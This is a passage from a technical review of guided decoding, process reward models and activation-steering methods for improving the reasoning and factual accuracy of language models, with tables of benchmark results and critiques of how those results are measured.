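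That is 18 solutions against 10, and luck could account for part of the difference. If one treats the two groups as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one point in the wrong direction to nine in the right one. GPT-3.5-turbo found a smaller drop, from 7.0% to 5.2%, on about 300 questions. The choice of questions is a bigger problem. The sample leaves out every question that greedy search got wrong, and those are the questions on which guidance could have turned a wrong answer into a right one. The figure of 5.0% therefore doesn't cover the reasoning behind the newly correct answers, which probably belong to harder problems. (Human counts of flawed solutions under tree search appear in "What people find when they read the reasoning".)

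The same experiments suggest that false-positive solutions, which reach the right answer through invalid steps, can make a scorer less accurate. The developers trained another scorer of the same size on whole solutions and had it choose among 40 finished samples from FLAN-T5. Its choices were correct on only 20.5% of GSM8K problems, fewer than with greedy search. The developers suspected that its positive examples included such solutions. When they used only the reference solutions as positive examples, accuracy improved but stayed below that of step-by-step guidance.

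The developers acknowledge that the quality of the sampled steps limits how well the method can perform. On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, guidance raised LLaMA 13B's accuracy from 29.3% to 33.9%, barely above the 33.3% expected from random guessing. They explain that most of the candidates were wrong, so the scorer had few correct ones to choose from.

### Letting the model rate its own steps

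Training a scorer this way requires reference solutions. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, did without them by having the model grade itself. The model that writes the solution also gets a second prompt, which asks in multiple-choice form whether the latest step is correct. The probability it gives to the option for "correct" is the score $C$. The search combines $C$ with $P$, the probability the model gave to the step when writing it:

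$$\mathcal{E} = \prod_t P(s_t)^{\lambda}\, C(s_t)^{1-\lambda}$$

At the chosen setting, $\lambda = 0.5$, both scores have equal weight. Using only one lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 80.2% to 74.5% or 77.1%, but the paper's formula and text conflict on which figure belongs to which score. When the search produces several solutions, it randomly selects which candidates to keep, favoring high scores, instead of always keeping the top $b$.

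The main experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote its steps as executable lines of Python. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.0% to 80.2%. The gain was 5.5 points on problems with fewer than seven steps and 9.8 points on the longest ones, which makes sense if the scorer removes some errors at every step. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no general-knowledge questions that Codex answered in prose, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 77.2%. Xie and colleagues found that the scores of right and wrong solutions differed substantially on arithmetic problems but hardly at all on commonsense questions.

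The experiments measured accuracy and did not count flawed reasoning, but the paper discusses a few solutions along with their scores. One question asks whether Columbus got his funding from the rulers of the Portuguese Empire. In one solution, the model reasoned that he did not because he was Italian and the Portuguese Empire was Portuguese. The answer is right but the argument is a non sequitur, and the model's self-evaluation gave it a low score. Self-evaluation can therefore catch some false-positive solutions.

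Other examples are less encouraging. One question was whether the goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite. The expected answer is yes, because Freya was a goddess of war, love and fertility. A chain that concluded "no" because Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek got high scores, while a chain that reached "yes" with phrases such as "it seems" got low ones. "No" is defensible as a literal reading, so this isn't a clear case of a falsehood scoring well. Xie and colleagues observed that hedged wording tends to lower the score, and they also saw a correct program lose points for poor variable names. A search with such a scorer favours assertive, tidy text over equally sound text that is hedged or untidy, much as it would with the scorer in the theoretical example that gave half a point for polish.

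### Checking that each step follows

*Deductive Beam Search* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower test of whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it. A small trained model scores each step from 0 to 1, and the search multiplies these scores along the chain. This partly addresses a problem from the previous section, where a scorer accepts "74 − 10 = 64" because the subtraction is correct, even though 74 is a false product from an earlier step. Multiplying the scores helps if the false product received a low score, because that score also lowers the total for any chain built on it, but it doesn't help if the scorer rated the product too highly.

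The researchers trained the scorer in two stages. First, they corrupted correct steps from arithmetic solutions by changing a number, using a later step too early, or inserting a step from another problem. Then Llama-2 7B wrote ten candidate steps at a time, and the first version of the scorer used a sharp drop in its own scores to select a presumed error. The method needs no human labels, so nobody confirmed that the selected steps were wrong. The final scorer may therefore have learned to reject some correct steps that the first version misjudged.

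On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 22.0% to 31.2% with Llama-2 7B and from 68.8% to 75.9% with ChatGPT. Gains were generally smaller on commonsense questions, and Llama-2 13B's accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 66.2% to 64.6%. A likely reason is that these questions depend on facts the model recalls, and checking the deduction doesn't verify those facts.

Zhu and colleagues tested the scorer separately on 500 cases, each mixing one reference step with nine steps from Llama-2 7B. The scorer ranked the reference step first in 41% of cases and among the top five in 86%, compared with 32% and 67% for ChatGPT and 10% and 50% by chance. These figures don't measure how often the scorer rates a false step too highly, since some of the nine alternatives may have been correct. The real search is also harder than the test because, once it has five survivors, it keeps five candidates out of 50 rather than five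 out of ten.

The evidence about the reasoning itself consists of two worked examples. In one, James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. Ordinary decoding produced "3 × 7 = 21 sprints", which the scorer rated 0.01. The next step multiplied 60 by 21 and got 1,320 instead of 1,260, but it scored 0.50. The guided search reached the correct total of 540 metres through sound steps. In this example, at least, the scorer was much better at detecting a misreading than a multiplication error.

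### What voting achieves without reading the steps

All three systems raise accuracy, but so does self-consistency, which uses no scorer. It samples several independent solutions and takes the most common final answer. It can also be combined with guided search by taking the most common answer among the guided solutions. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Scorer and model | Ordinary decoding | One guided solution | Vote without guidance | Vote with guidance |
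|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, FLAN-T5 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| GRACE, LLaMA 7B | 12.9 | 16.2 | 20.7 | 30.9 |
| Self-evaluation, Codex | 72.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 85.5 |
| Deductive, Llama-2 7B | 22.0 | 31.2 | 28.1 | 32.1 |
| Deductive, Llama-2 13B | 35.6 | 43.2 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| Deductive, Llama-2 70B | 41.7 | 58.3 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| Deductive, ChatGPT | 68.8 | 75.9 | 81.3 | 83.5 |

A single guided solution is always more accurate than ordinary decoding, by 3 to 17 points. But in four of the seven rows, voting without guidance is more accurate than the guided solution, and voting uses only final answers. An accuracy gain of this size is therefore not evidence that the reasoning steps have improved.

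In the GRACE experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo found reasoning errors in 7.0% of correctly answered solutions under greedy search and 9.8% under voting, although voting had raised accuracy. The increase may come from the randomness of sampling, since voting selects by answer and in theory should not change the proportion of bad explanations for that answer. Adding guidance to voting lowered the figure to 6.6%. This is better evidence for the scorer than the accuracy figures, although it relies on the judgement of a rather weak model.

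Guidance raises the accuracy of voting by 2 to 10 points, but sometimes takes many more tokens. With Codex, guided voting used about 550,000 tokens per problem, against 7,400 without guidance. Self-evaluation also depends on a capable model. When Zhu and colleagues ran it on GSM8K for comparison, ChatGPT rose from 68.8% to 71.3%, but Llama-2 7B went from 22.0% to 21.8%. A model may be unable to grade solutions to problems it can't solve.

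These models date from 2023 or earlier. In Joo and Klabjan's more recent experiments, even a small model reached 88% on GSM8K, so this test now leaves little room for improvement. Harder problems leave more room, but scorers also have the most trouble with them.

### When more search makes things worse

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that a scorer that helps with one solution may not help with 32. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and the harder MATH set, and built two kinds of scorer for each. The outcome-trained scorer estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. It was trained on 50 or 100 sampled solutions per problem, labelled only by their final answers. The other scorer, a process reward model, was trained on a public collection of solutions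 with a label for each step.

The experiments measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution has the right final answer. This is a best case, because someone still has to pick out the right solution. The comparison method was repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, 32 attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one right answer.

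On GSM8K, search with the process reward model started more than 20 points ahead of repeated sampling when each method returned one solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, the outcome-trained scorer lost its lead at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The next table shows the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH at each difficulty level from 1 (easiest) to 5. For the last two columns, the training data contained no problems of the level being tested.

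| Scorer and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | New Level 4 | New Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
| Outcome-trained, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +8.1 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

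The losses tend to grow with difficulty, and for the outcome-trained scorer they also grow when the difficulty level is new. The comparison favors guided search because it matches the number of finished solutions, not the amount of computation. To produce 32 solutions, guided search generates 256 candidate steps per round, while repeated sampling generates 32.

A simplified case shows how the lead can reverse. Suppose the scorer guides the search to a right answer on 60% of problems and discards every viable path on the rest, while a single unguided attempt has a 20% chance of success on each problem. If additional guided solutions succeed and fail on the same problems as the first, 32 of them still include a right answer for only 60% of problems, while 32 independent unguided attempts include one for more than 99%. Real searches are less extreme, but their surviving paths do depend on the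 same scorer.

### How the search loses viable paths

Yu and colleagues looked for the cause in failed searches that used the outcome-trained scorer and kept eight of 64 candidates per round. They had the model complete each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted it as viable if at least one attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and test, the search had viable partial solutions to choose from at some step but kept none of them. In the rest, the model failed to write a viable one.

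This method probably makes the scorer look somewhat worse than it is. With 64 candidates and 16 attempts each, one round on MATH involves 1,024 attempts. If all the candidates are hopeless but one attempt in a thousand reaches the right answer by luck, at least one candidate will count as viable in 64% of such rounds. The method would then count discarding that candidate as a scorer error, even though it was hardly worth keeping.

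Other results still suggest that the scorer limits guided search. Yu and colleagues looked only at the first step and generated up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had a viable path among them, but the scorer's success in keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Failures were most common when few of the candidates were viable. Both findings fit Joo and Klabjan's analysis of noisy scores.

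They then made the selection partly random by using a temperature to turn the scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 10, if scores run from 0 to 1, the best candidate is only about 1.1 times as likely to be selected as the worst. This nearly random draw kept a viable path more often than picking the top eight did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the two tests with a new level. A random draw can do better because the top eight by score can all contain the same overrated mistake. If eight of 64 candidates are viable, a random draw of eight includes at least one of them 68% of the time. These gains are for single rounds of selection, so they don't measure how many more problems the whole search would solve.

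Better scorers might shrink the problem. Yu and colleagues did not test larger scorers or larger training sets, and they suspect that noisy and missing labels in the public data weakened their process reward model. Their results therefore don't prove that every guided search falls behind at 32 solutions.

These experiments do not establish which method gives sounder explanations, because coverage and viability depend on the final answer. Repeated sampling may find more correct answers, but it does so by dropping the only part of the procedure that examines the reasoning steps.

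### Why text overlap is not a count of hallucinations

A program can mark short answers to mathematical problems right or wrong. For questions about documents, many studies instead measure how closely the response matches a reference text. In *Token-Guard*, Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026) used this approach to compare methods on seven sets of questions about subjects such as finance, medicine and American football. They tested their own new method and Xie's self-evaluation method, which they called "Guided Decoding". The table gives average F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

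| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without special decoding | 28.29 | 44.25 |
| Chain of thought | 34.63 | 45.10 |
| Self-evaluation guided search | 34.73 | 45.79 |
| Token-Guard | 51.03 | 53.98 |

Self-evaluation scored higher than the plain model by 6.4 points with Llama and 1.5 with Qwen, but the averages remained low. It beat an ordinary chain of thought by less than one point with either model, and produced about 20 times as many tokens in the timing tests. On the football questions, it scored below the plain model with both Llama and Qwen.

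F1 measures how many words the response shares with the reference:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in response} + \text{words in reference}}$$

If the reference is "The shop has 62 pens left", the false response "The shop has 64 pens left" shares five of six words and gets an F1 score of 83, while the correct response "62" gets 29. Average F1 can therefore be low when answers are correct but worded differently, and high even when some answers are false. In this comparison, F1 also applies only to the answer, so errors in the reasoning of a false-positive solution don't lower its score.

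The same caution applies to Token-Guard's much higher scores. The method rates each candidate token by its probability and by how similar its internal representation is to the average representation of the tokens already accepted. It then groups tokens into segments, rewrites weak segments and returns "cannot answer" if the result still scores too low. None of the token ratings compares a statement with the facts, so a false number that suits the context may pass easily.

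Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that the token check reduces hallucination, but it assumes a score that measures how likely a token is to be false. Given that assumption, the result follows from the reweighting formula in the theory section. However, the method accepts tokens with high scores, which in the proof are the tokens most likely to be false. Task-specific prompts also contribute to the results. Without them, Token-Guard's average F1 on two of the datasets fell from 56.2 to 43.9.

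F1 can give the same score to declining to answer and to confidently giving a wrong answer, as one of the football questions shows. In the passage, Frank Gore rushes for 148 yards in the first half and scores on a 61-yard run. The question is how many yards he scored, and the reference answer is 61. The plain model's response was that the passage didn't contain enough information, which was too cautious. The self-evaluation method's response correctly identified the 61-yard scoring run and the rushing total of 148, but then gave 148 as the correct answer, which didn't follow from these true premises. Both responses got an F1 of zero.

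## Tests of the scorers that guide the search

Researchers test a scorer separately from the search by giving it finished solutions in which people have located the mistakes. Scorers miss many of these mistakes, partly because of the labels they are trained on.

### Where the training labels come from

A process reward model learns from solutions in which each step is labeled, usually "right" or "wrong". Human annotators are the most direct source of these labels. PRM800K, a public collection from 2023, has about 712,000 human labels for 98,000 solutions to math problems. Human annotation on that scale is expensive, so many developers produce labels automatically.

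A language model can judge each step automatically, but it may accept mistakes that read well. *GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o approved a solution's total of 570 for nine quiz scores that add up to 630. GPT-4o also approved 26/41 as a fraction smaller than 4/7, although 26/41 is about 0.63 and 4/7 is about 0.57.

Another method labels each step by sampling continuations. A model completes the solution several times from that step, and the label depends on how many completions reach the right final answer. Zhang and colleagues object that this can reward flawed steps and that it penalises sound ones when a later mistake makes the final answer wrong.

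Suppose the question is whether 91 is prime, which it isn't, because 91 = 7 × 13. One candidate step is "91 is divisible by 3". This is false, but all ten completions from it end with the correct answer, "not prime", so the step gets the highest possible label, 1.0. Another candidate is "91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5". This is true, but four of the ten completions end with "prime" without checking further divisors, so the step gets only 0.6. Such labels are most likely for questions with few possible answers, because a bad argument can easily end on the right one.

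GroundedPRM, the scorer that Zhang and colleagues built, uses labels based on both the individual steps, which the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha checks, and the final answer. The formula adds a step's own result (+1 or −1) to a weighted average of the later results and a bonus for a right answer. A false step that Wolfram Alpha would reject, such as the claim that 91 is divisible by 3, can therefore get a positive total if the later steps pass and the final answer is right.

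### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench, the human-annotated test from the first section, gives the scorer a problem and a solution in numbered steps. The scorer must return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Later steps do not count because it is often unclear how to label a step that builds on a mistake.

The result is an F1 score, unrelated to the word-overlap score of the same name. If $a$ is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the scorer finds the exact first error, and $b$ is the percentage of sound solutions it approves, then

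$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A scorer that approves every solution gets zero. One that finds the first error in 20% of flawed solutions and approves 95% of sound ones gets 33.

GroundedPRM scored 39.7 on average. The score fell to 35.0 when Zhang and colleagues trained it only on the program's checks, and to 1.7 when they used only final answers. The 1.7 is probably too low to be typical of answer-based labels, because six other scorers trained on labels of that general kind scored 27 to 32. A score near zero usually means a scorer gives almost every solution the same verdict.

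Zhang and colleagues also used ten scorers to guide Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through six mathematics tests. At each step the model wrote eight candidates and the search kept the highest-scoring one. The model averaged 40.3% correct answers without guidance and 42.4% with GroundedPRM, the best result. Seven of the ten scorers lowered the average, by up to 2.6 points. An eighth may have done so too, because the paper reports its average as 41.9%, but its scores on the six tests average 38.8%. Most of these differences are small, and two of the tests have 40 problems or fewer, but most of the scorers brought no clear benefit even in correct answers.

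### How often scorers accept wrong steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares how often scorers accept wrong steps and reject right ones. The table gives the percentages on PRMBench, the test with planted errors.

| Scorer | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.3 | 4.6 |
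| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8 | 17.1 |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1 | 47.8 |

The first two are conventional process reward models, which output a score directly. They overcredit more than two thirds of the wrong steps. Planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than a model's own mistakes, so the rates in a real search could differ.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias partly to an imbalance in the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are right, but only 14.2% of whole solutions are. The figures differ because one mistake makes a whole solution wrong, even if the seven steps before it are right. The usual training method scores each step separately, so a scorer that approves every step is correct on 73% of this data.

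The imbalance is probably only part of the explanation. The Qwen scorer learned from other labels, which its developers obtained by combining sampled completions with a model's judgement. When Agrawal and colleagues retrained it on matched right and wrong steps with the usual method, the rate of overcrediting fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. (That retraining did start from a scorer that already had the bias.)

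### Why accepting a wrong step does more harm

Agrawal and colleagues analyse a scorer that accepts or rejects whole solutions, in a system that returns one of the accepted ones. The scorer accepts wrong solutions at rate $\alpha$ and rejects right ones at rate $\beta$. More sampling can make up for rejected right solutions but not for accepted wrong ones. By the filter formula in the theory section, the chance of returning a right solution with unlimited samples equals the share of accepted solutions that are right. If 30% of the sampled solutions are right, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0$, this limit is 68%. If instead $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, only 15% of the samples pass, but all of them are right. The chance that at least one sample passes is then 93% with 16 samples and 99% with 32.

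Scoring a step too highly also harms the rest of a guided search, because the search continues from that step and later steps may rely on it.

However, the theorem sets one type of error to zero at a time, and real scorers make both. In the example with $\alpha = 0.2$, rejecting half of the right solutions lowers the limit from 68% to 52%. So once a scorer accepts any wrong solutions, rejecting right ones lowers the limit as well as slowing the search. The harm is greater in a step-by-step search, which cannot restore a deleted step. For a given share of right solutions among the samples, the limit depends on $\alpha/(1-\beta)$, the rate at which wrong solutions pass divided by the rate at which right ones pass.

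### Training the scorer to rank

PRISM, the remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose, trains a scorer to rank steps instead of labelling them one by one. Each training example pairs a right and a wrong next step for the same partial solution. If their scores are $r^+$ and $r^-$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the right step scores 0.85 and a wrong one, which is sound apart from a slip at the end, scores 0.80. The usual method pushes the 0.80 towards zero, which may also lower the scores of sound steps that look similar. PRISM only widens the gap between the two. GRACE, the 2023 decoder, used much the same principle.

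PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues added more by treating later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps, which brought the total to about 220,000 without new human labels. In the pens problem, "72 − 10 = 62" would be a wrong first step because it needs the 72 from an earlier step. The equation is correct, so a pair like this trains the scorer to judge the order of steps more than their accuracy.

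PRISM trains first on pairs whose scores are far apart, then on closer ones. It leaves out pairs in which the scorer prefers the wrong step, on the grounds that they are too hard to learn from reliably. As a result, it doesn't train directly on the most serious cases of overcrediting.

On PRMBench, the retrained Qwen scorer accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, and rejected 12.7% of right steps, up from under 5%. The ratio $\alpha/(1-\beta)$ fell from 0.73 to 0.54, so the scorer became better at telling wrong steps from right ones, not just stricter. Ranking with 12,000 pairs reduced overcrediting to 61.1%, and most of the remaining gain came with the additional pairs. Because about 86% of the steps in the test are right, the share of wrong steps among those accepted fell only from 10.6% to 8.1%.

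The paper's detailed results don't support the abstract's additional claim of a better F1 score on ProcessBench. With two apparently swapped columns corrected, the average F1 over the four sets fell from about 73 to about 72. The retrained scorer found the first error in more flawed solutions but also flagged errors in more sound ones.

Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM improved accuracy by up to 22% in guided search and up to 33% when choosing among finished solutions. These figures measure only the accuracy of final answers.

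### Outside mathematics

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, apply the ProcessBench task to 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five types of logical reasoning. Fifteen models wrote the solutions. Three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each, and the researchers kept only those on which at least two agreed. The table compares F1 scores for some of the models they tested. The last three are general-purpose language models prompted to find the first error.

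| Model | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | Science and logic (LSR-Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 63.8 |

The 13 process reward models in the study averaged 57 on mathematics and 22 on science and logic. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer did worst on abductive problems, which ask for the cause of an observation. It found the first error in only 4.5% of the flawed solutions but approved 83.2% of the sound ones.

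Part of the drop probably comes from the test itself. Solutions in LSR-Ben average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, so the exact step is harder to pick out. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash lost about 20 points. But the large Qwen scorer lost 41, and its training on mathematics is a likely reason. VersaPRM, which was also trained on other subjects, lost only 17, although it started from a much lower score.

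Sun and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. A knowledge error introduces a false outside fact, a factual error contradicts the question, and a logical error draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. The next table gives averages for the four best process reward models and the four best general-purpose models. "Missed" is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model passed over the first wrong step, and "too early" is the percentage in which it flagged a sound step before the first wrong one.

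| Type of error | Process reward models: missed | Too early | General-purpose models: missed | Too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 67.2 | 14.1 | 28.9 | 23.8 |
| Factual | 51.2 | 21.7 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Calculation | 54.7 | 22.3 | 36.3 | 27.9 |
| Logical | 50.5 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 30.0 |
| All, including others | 52.7 | 22.7 | 26.6 | 28.6 |

Even these four process reward models identified the exact first error in only about a quarter of the flawed solutions. They did worst on knowledge errors. A false outside fact can fit the question and lead to valid inferences, and a scorer without the correct fact then can't detect the error from the text. A robustness study from March 2026 found that scorers may respond more to the style of reasoning than to its logic.

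General-purpose models missed about half as many errors but raised more false alarms. GPT-5.5 was the most extreme case, missing the first error in 18.1% of flawed solutions and flagging an earlier, sound step in 41.7%. A search guided by such a scorer would keep fewer errors but also discard many sound steps.

### Scorers that reason before judging

Conventional scorers must detect mistakes without writing out a calculation or an argument. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) propose ThinkPRM, a scorer that first writes a check of each step and ends each check with "correct" or "incorrect". The program then adds the question "Is the solution correct?" and uses the probability of "yes", relative to "no", as the score.

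To train ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues had another reasoning model write checks of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 checks in which every verdict matched the human labels. This required only about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, they trained a conventional scorer from the same base model on all 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than the conventional scorer on ProcessBench. In guided search on 100 problems from MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM led to accuracy about 5 points higher than its conventional counterpart did.

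ThinkPRM's extra training used only mathematics, but it also did better at choosing among finished solutions in other subjects, by 8 percentage points on physics and 4.5 on programming. The physics test has 86 questions, so the gain there is about seven more correct answers.

The source of the labels mattered here too. Khalifa and colleagues trained another version on checks whose last verdict matched whether the final answer was correct, ignoring the verdicts on earlier steps. It guided the search much less well than the version trained with step labels, even though it had 128,000 training examples and the other had 65,000.

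GroundedPRM, which also explains its verdicts, gives more direct evidence that writing out the check helps. When Zhang and colleagues had the trained scorer give verdicts without explanations, its F1 score fell from 39.7 to 28.8.

In the PRMBench comparison, ThinkPRM accepted 49.1% of wrong steps, about 20 percentage points less than the Qwen scorer. Its training examples were even more imbalanced than PRM800K, with 92.3% of steps right, which is another reason to doubt that imbalance alone causes overcrediting. GenPRM, which also reasons before judging, accepted only 26.1% of wrong steps but rejected nearly half of the right ones. The ratio $\alpha/(1-\beta)$ is 0.59 for ThinkPRM and 0.50 for GenPRM, compared with 0.73 for the Qwen scorer. PRISM writes no reasoning, but its ratio of 0.54 is between those of ThinkPRM and GenPRM, so better training can achieve a similar improvement with less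 computation during scoring.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by running the same general-purpose models with extended thinking off and on. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Model | Mathematics: off | On | Science and logic: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 | 29.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 | 36.7 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
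| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 | 50.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 84.4 | 63.8 | 64.4 |

Thinking helped every model on average, but not on every subject. Qwen3-4B gained almost 20 points on mathematics and only 3 on science and logic. On abductive problems, its score fell from 19.0 to 5.8. Even with thinking on, the best model scored 20 points lower on science and logic than on mathematics.

Khalifa and colleagues mention other weaknesses of ThinkPRM besides the extra computation. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which gives a search little basis for ranking candidates that all look acceptable. Once it has judged a step to be wrong, it is also more likely to judge later steps to be wrong.

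The written check is also a chain of thought, so it can contain the same faults as the solution. Khalifa and colleagues show one incorrect check from a reasoning model without ThinkPRM's extra training. The model labeled one step of a geometry proof "a bit hand-wavy" and questioned several others. Its verdict was still "yes, but with some reservations", so a search that used only the verdict would have kept the proof.

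## Experiments that steer a model's activations toward truth or confidence

The methods in this section act on the computation that produces each token, whereas the scorers in the previous section rate steps the model has already written. DoLa compares the predictions of different layers, and the others edit the model's activations. As with guided search, the experiments mostly measure the result by the final answer.

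### Contrasting layers

A language model normally computes its logits from the activations of the last layer. Applying the same output step to an earlier layer gives a rough prediction of the next token before the later layers have run. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, examined these early predictions in LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Predictions of names and dates were still changing in the last few layers, while predictions of words such as "the" had settled by the middle ones. They inferred that the late changes add factual knowledge, and designed a decoder to amplify them. For each token, it works as follows:

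1. The decoder computes the final distribution $q_N$ and the distributions of several earlier layers.
2. It picks the earlier layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from the final one.
3. It discards every token with less than a tenth of the final probability of the top token.
4. It gives each remaining token $x$ a new probability:

$$\hat{p}(x) \propto \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

Suppose the model has to name the capital of Washington state. The last layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.50, "Olympia" 0.30 and "Tacoma" 0.04, while the earlier layer gives them 0.50, 0.05 and 0.001. Dividing the last layer's probabilities by the earlier layer's gives ratios of 1 for Seattle, 6 for Olympia and 40 for Tacoma. Tacoma is excluded despite having the highest ratio, because its last-layer probability is below the cutoff of 0.05. Rescaling the other two ratios to sum to 1 raises Olympia, the right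 answer, from 0.30 to 0.86.

A high ratio only means that the later layers raised a token's probability. If the model learned a false date in training, those layers may make the false date more likely, and Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa can't correct such misinformation. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) question the assumption that the last layer is the most reliable in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*. They concluded from the entropy of each layer's predictions that the upper layers of LLaMA-7B are often confident but wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

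The DoLa experiments also used TruthfulQA. With LLaMA-7B, the share of truthful answers rose from 30.4% to 42.1%. With the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, it fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, although the paper describes the gains in truthfulness as consistent. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and DoLa cut the larger model's use of that reply from 38.1% of questions to 8.2%. Its score for answers that are both truthful and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, so it gave more useful answers but also more false ones. For example, it had declined to comment on the effects of red shoes, but with DoLa it claimed that they make it harder to hide.

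Two of the tests required a chain of thought. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points for the four sizes of LLaMA. On GSM8K, it rose by 1.3 to 2.8 points for the three larger models and fell from 10.8% to 10.5% for the smallest. When Chuang and colleagues contrasted the larger models with LLaMA-7B instead of with their own early layers, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5 to 8 points. They suggest that LLaMA-7B can already reason to some extent, so the contrast removes some of that ability along with the errors.

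### A fixed direction for truth

Inference-time intervention edits a model's activations. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) ran 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, each labelled true or false, through LLaMA-7B. For every attention head, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the head's activations whether the answer is true. The best probe was right on 83.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

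The method then selects the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and changes the output $x$ of each one to

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,v$$

The direction $v$ runs from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength, which Li and colleagues set to 15. The addition to each head is the same at every token and for every question.

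Steering raised the share of truthful answers from 31.6% to 49.1% with LLaMA-7B, and from 32.7% to 66.6% with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. Stronger steering also produced more replies of "I have no comment". The directions learned from TruthfulQA improved multiple-choice accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points on three other sets of factual questions, which is some evidence that they are not specific to that test. None of these experiments examined a chain of reasoning.

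Li and colleagues also compared several steering directions. The direction given by a probe's weights, which best separates true answers from false ones, was much less effective than the difference between the averages. Steering along the probe's direction raised the share of truthful answers from 31.6% to only 36.3%, while using the difference between the averages raised it to 45.1%. A random direction gave 32.3%.

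TruthX (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) also uses a learned direction. *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) describes it as editing the model's internal representations in a "truthful space". In its basic form, it still adds a fixed displacement at every token, as in the rule $h' = h + \alpha v$ from the first section, but its edits aren't limited to attention heads. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) gives typical settings for Llama-2 7B as ten edited layers and a strength of 4.5. A later method, *TruthFlow* (2025), trains a second model to generate a different correction for each question.

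### A step toward confidence

In September 2026, Liu, Hou and colleagues introduced USteer in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*. The method needs no labels or training. It recalculates the steering direction at every token, using a measure of the model's confidence.

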